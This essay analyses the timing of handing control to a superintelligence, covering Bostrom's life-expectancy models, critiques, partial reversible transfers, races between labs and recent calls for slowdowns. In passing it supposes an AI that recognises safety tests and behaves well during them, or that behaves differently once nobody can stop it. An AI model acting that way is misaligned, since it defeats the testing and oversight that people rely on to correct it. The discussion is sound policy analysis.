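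A superintelligence might be the most reliable guardian of such a state. People could tell it to prevent wars, coups and rival superintelligences and otherwise leave the future open. They could do this without settling the meaning of life, but they would have to decide what counts as a coup, how much danger justifies interference and whether a society may close off options for its own children. They could correct these answers as they learned, as long as they could still dismiss the superintelligence. Otherwise, keeping the future open would become its ultimate goal, and it might prevent people from ever making a choice they had good reason to make.

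## When to cede control

Postponing a handover until humans have settled more of their goals keeps their options open, but many people will die during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will soon do so anyway, so the patient has to decide whether to have the operation now or wait for a better surgeon.

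Bostrom writes about launching a superintelligence, which isn't always the same as ceding control, since people might launch a system they can still switch off. But in his models, the launch is a single event that either succeeds permanently or kills everyone, so they fit an irrevocable handover quite well.

### Life expectancy with and without a launch

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch now or never launch. Without a launch, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

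$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad x < 97\%$$

By this standard, an average person should accept a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies. This result comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year life expectancy that would follow success. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The limit also depends on how much people value distant years. If they care 3 per cent less about each further year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today, and Bostrom's formula puts the limit at about 44 per cent instead of 97. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to about 72 per cent. Aversion to gambling matters less. Few people would toss a coin that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them, and Bostrom represents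 this reluctance with a curve from health economics. Without discounting, the curve lowers the limit from 97 to about 93 per cent.

Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### How long to wait for a better surgeon

A delay gives researchers time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of failure starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r*. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, life expectancy is highest when the launch happens at

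$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

A zero or negative answer means that people should launch at once. For a risk that starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest when the risk falls fairly slowly. If the risk barely falls, people die while they wait and gain little safety in return, and if it falls very fast, the system is soon safe enough to launch. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. When the risk starts low, launching as soon as possible is nearly always best in his model.

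Bostrom also thinks a pause is more useful at some times than at others. Before the system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress at first, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and very little after that. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, people should speed up development to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

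Pausing would also be hardest once the system is finished, because its owner would then have the most to gain from using it and rivals would have the most reason to steal it. A plan that relies on a pause at that point needs someone other than the owner to enforce it.

Safety tests can help people decide when to end the pause. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so one pass lowers the expected risk to about 20 per cent and one failure raises it to about 80 per cent. It is therefore better to choose a policy, such as launching after a certain run of passes, than to fix a date in advance. But if a dangerous system could recognise the tests and behave well during them, a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety.

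### Whose survival counts

A simpler rule makes it easier to see what drives these results. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability of catastrophe if control passes at time *t*, and let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly chance that something else ends the wait in disaster. The chance of reaching a successful transfer at time *t* is

$$S(t)=e^{-ht}\,\big(1-p(t)\big)$$

This chance keeps rising for as long as

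$$\frac{-p'(t)}{1-p(t)} > h$$

The left-hand side is the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success, and the right-hand side is the yearly loss from delay. People should wait while the gain exceeds the loss.

This example uses invented numbers, not Bostrom's. Suppose *p* starts at 20 per cent and halves every five years. Someone with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years has a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 per cent. If *h* is that risk, the gain from waiting longer outweighs the risk of death for only about 2 years, by which time *p* is about 15 per cent. But someone who cares whether humanity ever makes a successful transfer should count only hazards that would end humanity. If those come to 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is about 24 years, by which time *p* is about 0.7 per cent.

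| When control passes | Chance that an average living person sees a successful transfer | Chance that humanity reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 80% |
| In 2 years | 81% | 85% |
| In 24 years | 54% | 97% |

The two answers are based on the same beliefs about AI and differ only in whose survival counts. Someone who weighted the two chances in the table equally would wait between six and seven years.

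People alive today also have different interests. In this example, the gain from waiting starts at about 3.5 per cent a year, so an immediate handover is best for anyone whose yearly risk of death is higher than that. In rich countries, that is roughly people in their late seventies and older. A healthy 20-year-old's risk is so low that, for now, their interest in waiting is close to humanity's. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the wait.

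Caring about the whole future doesn't always justify waiting for decades. If wars and engineered diseases put the yearly risk of extinction at 1 per cent, the best wait in the example would be about 8 years. However, on an impersonal view, the comfortable case, in which humans keep only Earth, may also count as a catastrophe. Counting it as one means starting with a higher risk, *p*, and each doubling of *p* adds five years to the wait. Bostrom argued from the impersonal view in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

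### Consent and fates other than death

Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's approach alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today and considers how long and how well they live instead of what they want. Many people care about generations they will never meet. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and would think it mad to ask.

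Häggström also points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the odds. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but he thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. This condition seems reasonable for a decision that nobody can reverse, though a healthy majority that refused the gamble would also deny it to dying people who would gladly take it.

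His harshest charge is that Bostrom has set up a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Readers may conclude that speed is wise, while Bostrom can reply that he only worked out what one moral view implies. The charge is partly unfair, since the paper's subtitle mentions existing people and the text states its limits several times. But the conclusion offers a slogan for practical use, and readers tend to repeat slogans without their qualifications.

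An average lifespan can also hide who is harmed to raise it. Bostrom notes that the risk of doom can be read as the expected share of the population that dies at the launch. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore count as a slight improvement, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42 years, two more than the present average. Almost anyone would call this mass murder. A defender could answer that sharing a risk equally is different from sacrificing most people for the others, but life expectancy alone doesn't capture that difference.

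Another weakness matters more for the question of human interests. The model treats every failure as death, but a superintelligence with a bad goal might keep people alive. Let *F* be the value of life after a failed handover, measured in years of ordinary life. The limit on acceptable risk becomes

$$x < \frac{1400-40}{1400-F}$$

If *F* is zero, the limit is 97 per cent as before. If *F* is above 40, people live better under the failed superintelligence than they do now, and no risk of failure is too high. For this reason, Bostrom grants that the tolerable risk of misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100 per cent. But *F* could also be negative, because people might survive in a state worse than death. If *F* were −1,400, the limit would fall to about 49 per cent, and if it were −14,000, to about 9 per cent.

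A model that maximises lifespan can't account for humans' loss of influence. It would count 1,400 healthy years in a human zoo as a complete success, so lifespan is the wrong thing to maximise for anyone who minds that outcome.

### Whether waiting settles anything

The waiting rule assumes that *p* falls with time. Engineers can reasonably expect to get better at making a machine pursue the goal they give it, but people may not get better at choosing the goal. Let *a* be the chance that the machine doesn't pursue its intended goal, and *b* the chance that the intended goal is itself disastrous. If the two are independent, then

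$$1-p=(1-a)(1-b), \qquad \frac{-p'}{1-p}=\frac{-a'}{1-a}+\frac{-b'}{1-b}$$

Suppose the starting risk of 20 per cent consists of 10 per cent from *a* and about 11 per cent from *b*, and that *a* halves every five years while *b* never changes. Waiting does not reduce *b*, so *b* is no reason to delay, however large it is. In this case the average living person should no longer wait at all. Humanity should still wait 19 years, but its chance of success would be only 87 per cent instead of 97.

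Tegmark's warning therefore supports waiting only if people would use the time to make progress on their goals. Philosophers have discussed the purpose of life for more than two thousand years without agreeing, which suggests that progress could be slow. People have agreed faster on some moral questions, though. Most governments today would set a machine a goal that included an equal say for women, but few would have in 1800. People might also make quicker progress on limits and procedures than on ultimate goals.

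Bostrom expects rapid progress once a system exists, but that progress probably wouldn't extend to this part of the risk. Laboratory tests that can find a machine's faults can't show whether people would be glad of its goal after a thousand years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, and is not fixed in advance. If so, delay lowers *p* only by giving people time for the work that reduces the risk. A five-year pause in which nobody studied safety would lead to as many deaths as any other five-year pause and achieve nothing.

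Waiting has an extra value that a steadily falling *p* doesn't reflect, because people can hand over control later but can't take it back once they have. Suppose there is again a 20 per cent chance that a system is unsafe, that a perfectly reliable test would take one year, and that repairing an unsafe system would take another five. An average person has an 80 per cent chance of a good result from handing over at once. If everyone waits for the test, and for the repair if it is needed, that chance rises to 95 per cent, even allowing for the risk of dying in the meantime. If no repair were possible, the chance would be 78 per cent, slightly worse than handing over immediately, although people would then keep their ordinary lives if the system were unsafe, instead of being killed by it. So the extra value depends on being able to act on the test result.

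Delay can also have irreversible consequences. Nobody can revive the people who die during it, and Bostrom warns that a temporary ban might become permanent because each postponement looks reasonable. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute.

### Handing over some decisions and keeping others

People can transfer some decisions and keep the rest, or transfer decisions for a fixed period and take them back if things go badly. Both arrangements fall short of fully ceding control, but they could bring some of the benefits early and give people experience of how the system behaves.

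The best candidates for early transfer are decisions where people would soon notice a mistake, could limit the damage and could give the job to someone else.

| Decision | When people would notice a mistake | Whether they could undo it | When to transfer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing traffic lights | Within minutes | Yes | Early |
| Proposing new drugs, with clinical trials as usual | During the trials | Mostly | Early |
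| Allocating hospital beds | Within days | Not for every patient | Early, with a right of appeal |
| Designing and training the next AI system | Perhaps years later | Perhaps not | Late |
| Commanding the army and police | Perhaps too late | Not if they obey only the AI | Last, if ever |

AI research belongs near the bottom of the table because a hidden fault in one system could pass to its successors, which might then take over further decisions. Developers have begun to treat it as a special case. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. These periods are short, but they let people examine a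 new model before deciding whether to use it to develop its successors.

Early transfer could also weaken the case for a complete handover. In Bostrom's models, the main reason to hurry is that people die of disease and ageing. If correctable AI systems helped doctors cut the yearly risk of death by 90 per cent, the average person's best wait in the earlier example would grow from about 2 years to about 17. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would push the best date back considerably, but doubts it would come quickly because new treatments need long trials. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) is more hopeful and believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people could have much of what they want from a superintelligence without giving it power they can't take back.

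Giving a system partial control is a limited test of how it would behave with full control. People might let a system govern an island for ten years and find that everyone there was content. But the system would know that the rest of the world could end the experiment, and it might behave differently once nobody could stop it.

Transfers can also become less reversible over time. A city that hands its traffic lights to an AI and dismisses its engineers can still switch the AI off, but it may no longer be able to run the lights itself. If a transfer has a 20 per cent chance of going wrong and people can reverse 95 per cent of failures, the chance of permanent failure is 1 per cent. If growing dependence lets them reverse only half, the chance rises to 10 per cent. Transfers would be easier to reverse if the powers expired unless people renewed them, human staff kept practising the work, and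 independent suppliers could take over. These safeguards cost money, and the economic pressures that can gradually disempower people also give firms and governments reasons to cut them.

### Rivals and deadlines

Developers can't choose the date freely if someone else may act first. Suppose a rival has a yearly chance *c* of handing over control before they do, and its handover would fail with probability *p*ᵣ. They should then wait only while

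$$-p' > h\,(1-p) + c\,(p_r - p)$$

The last term is the loss from leaving the decision to someone more reckless. In the example where *p* starts at 20 per cent and halves every five years, the best wait for humanity as a whole was about 24 years. If there is also a rival with a 10 per cent chance of acting each year and a failure risk that stays at 40 per cent, the best wait drops to about one year. If the rival's risk also halves every five years, the best wait is about 15 years. A careful developer can therefore give everyone more time by sharing its safety methods, even with a competitor it dislikes.

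This reasoning is dangerous in practice, because two laboratories can each believe that the other is more reckless. Both will then rush to act first, and may hand over control far earlier than either thinks wise. A shared limit would remove much of this pressure. Business Standard reported that OpenAI wants industry standards so that companies that take longer over testing don't lose out to faster competitors.

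Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts present leads at a few months at most, so such a pause would be short. Governments could impose a longer one, but that would carry other risks. Work might move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might shift it into secret military projects, where a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. And an international authority strong enough to prevent all of this might itself become tyrannical.

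A human power grab, or the fear of one, could force the timing of a handover to AI. A president or company chief might use an obedient AI to take control of a country. The AI would still answer to a human, but everyone else would have lost their say in any later handover, and an ageing ruler might leave the AI in control to keep out a successor. People who feared a permanent dictatorship might prefer to give control to an impartial superintelligence first, even at considerable risk. In the waiting rule, the yearly chance of a permanent dictatorship is part of *h*. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* says that no company or small group of companies should control the economy or the basic structure of society, but a developer's statement of principle won't stop a government that controls the developer.

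### Positions on delay and prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most restrictive well-known proposal. As Bostrom summarises their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they want nations to enforce a global treaty, with no end date, banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. They seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically enhanced researchers help to prepare for it. Concern for people alive now, as well as for future generations, can also support a delay. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and halves every 50 years, Bostrom's formula recommends waiting about 33 years for the sake of people alive now.

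The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Public support resembles the consent that Häggström found missing in Bostrom. Neither condition requires an answer to the old questions about meaning and purpose, so both are less philosophically demanding than what Tegmark, who heads the institute, called for in his 2014 essay.

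In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask for an immediate pause. They wrote that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and political means to coordinate a slowdown.

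In September, Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, though he said progress would still seem fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he doesn't want to halt training, but thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed permanent outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

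The endorsements didn't all mean the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but a company could still rely on a withheld model to run its own research, where people might first lose control.

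The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI went further on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and asked that the US government have the power to temporarily halt dangerous development. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) noted that smaller internal research would continue. Six weeks is much shorter than the waits in the models, but Amodei called it very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

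OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence followed hours later. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's reason, as quoted in The Business Times, was that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Giving the system better goals would not remove this worry. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise says that powerful systems must remain subject to human control. Taken literally, that means people should never cede control in Tegmark's sense. OpenAI's *Our principles* allows for pauses, since the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before continuing.

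Others argue for speed. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that AI needs a special framework because human extinction carries extraordinary moral weight. Someone who judged AI with ordinary policy tools would give more weight to patients who could be cured sooner, and would probably choose to wait closer to 2 years than 24.

Any of these delays would require rivals to trust or check on one another. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Satellites could count missile silos, but inspectors would need access to the computers in a data centre to tell whether they were serving customers or training the next model.
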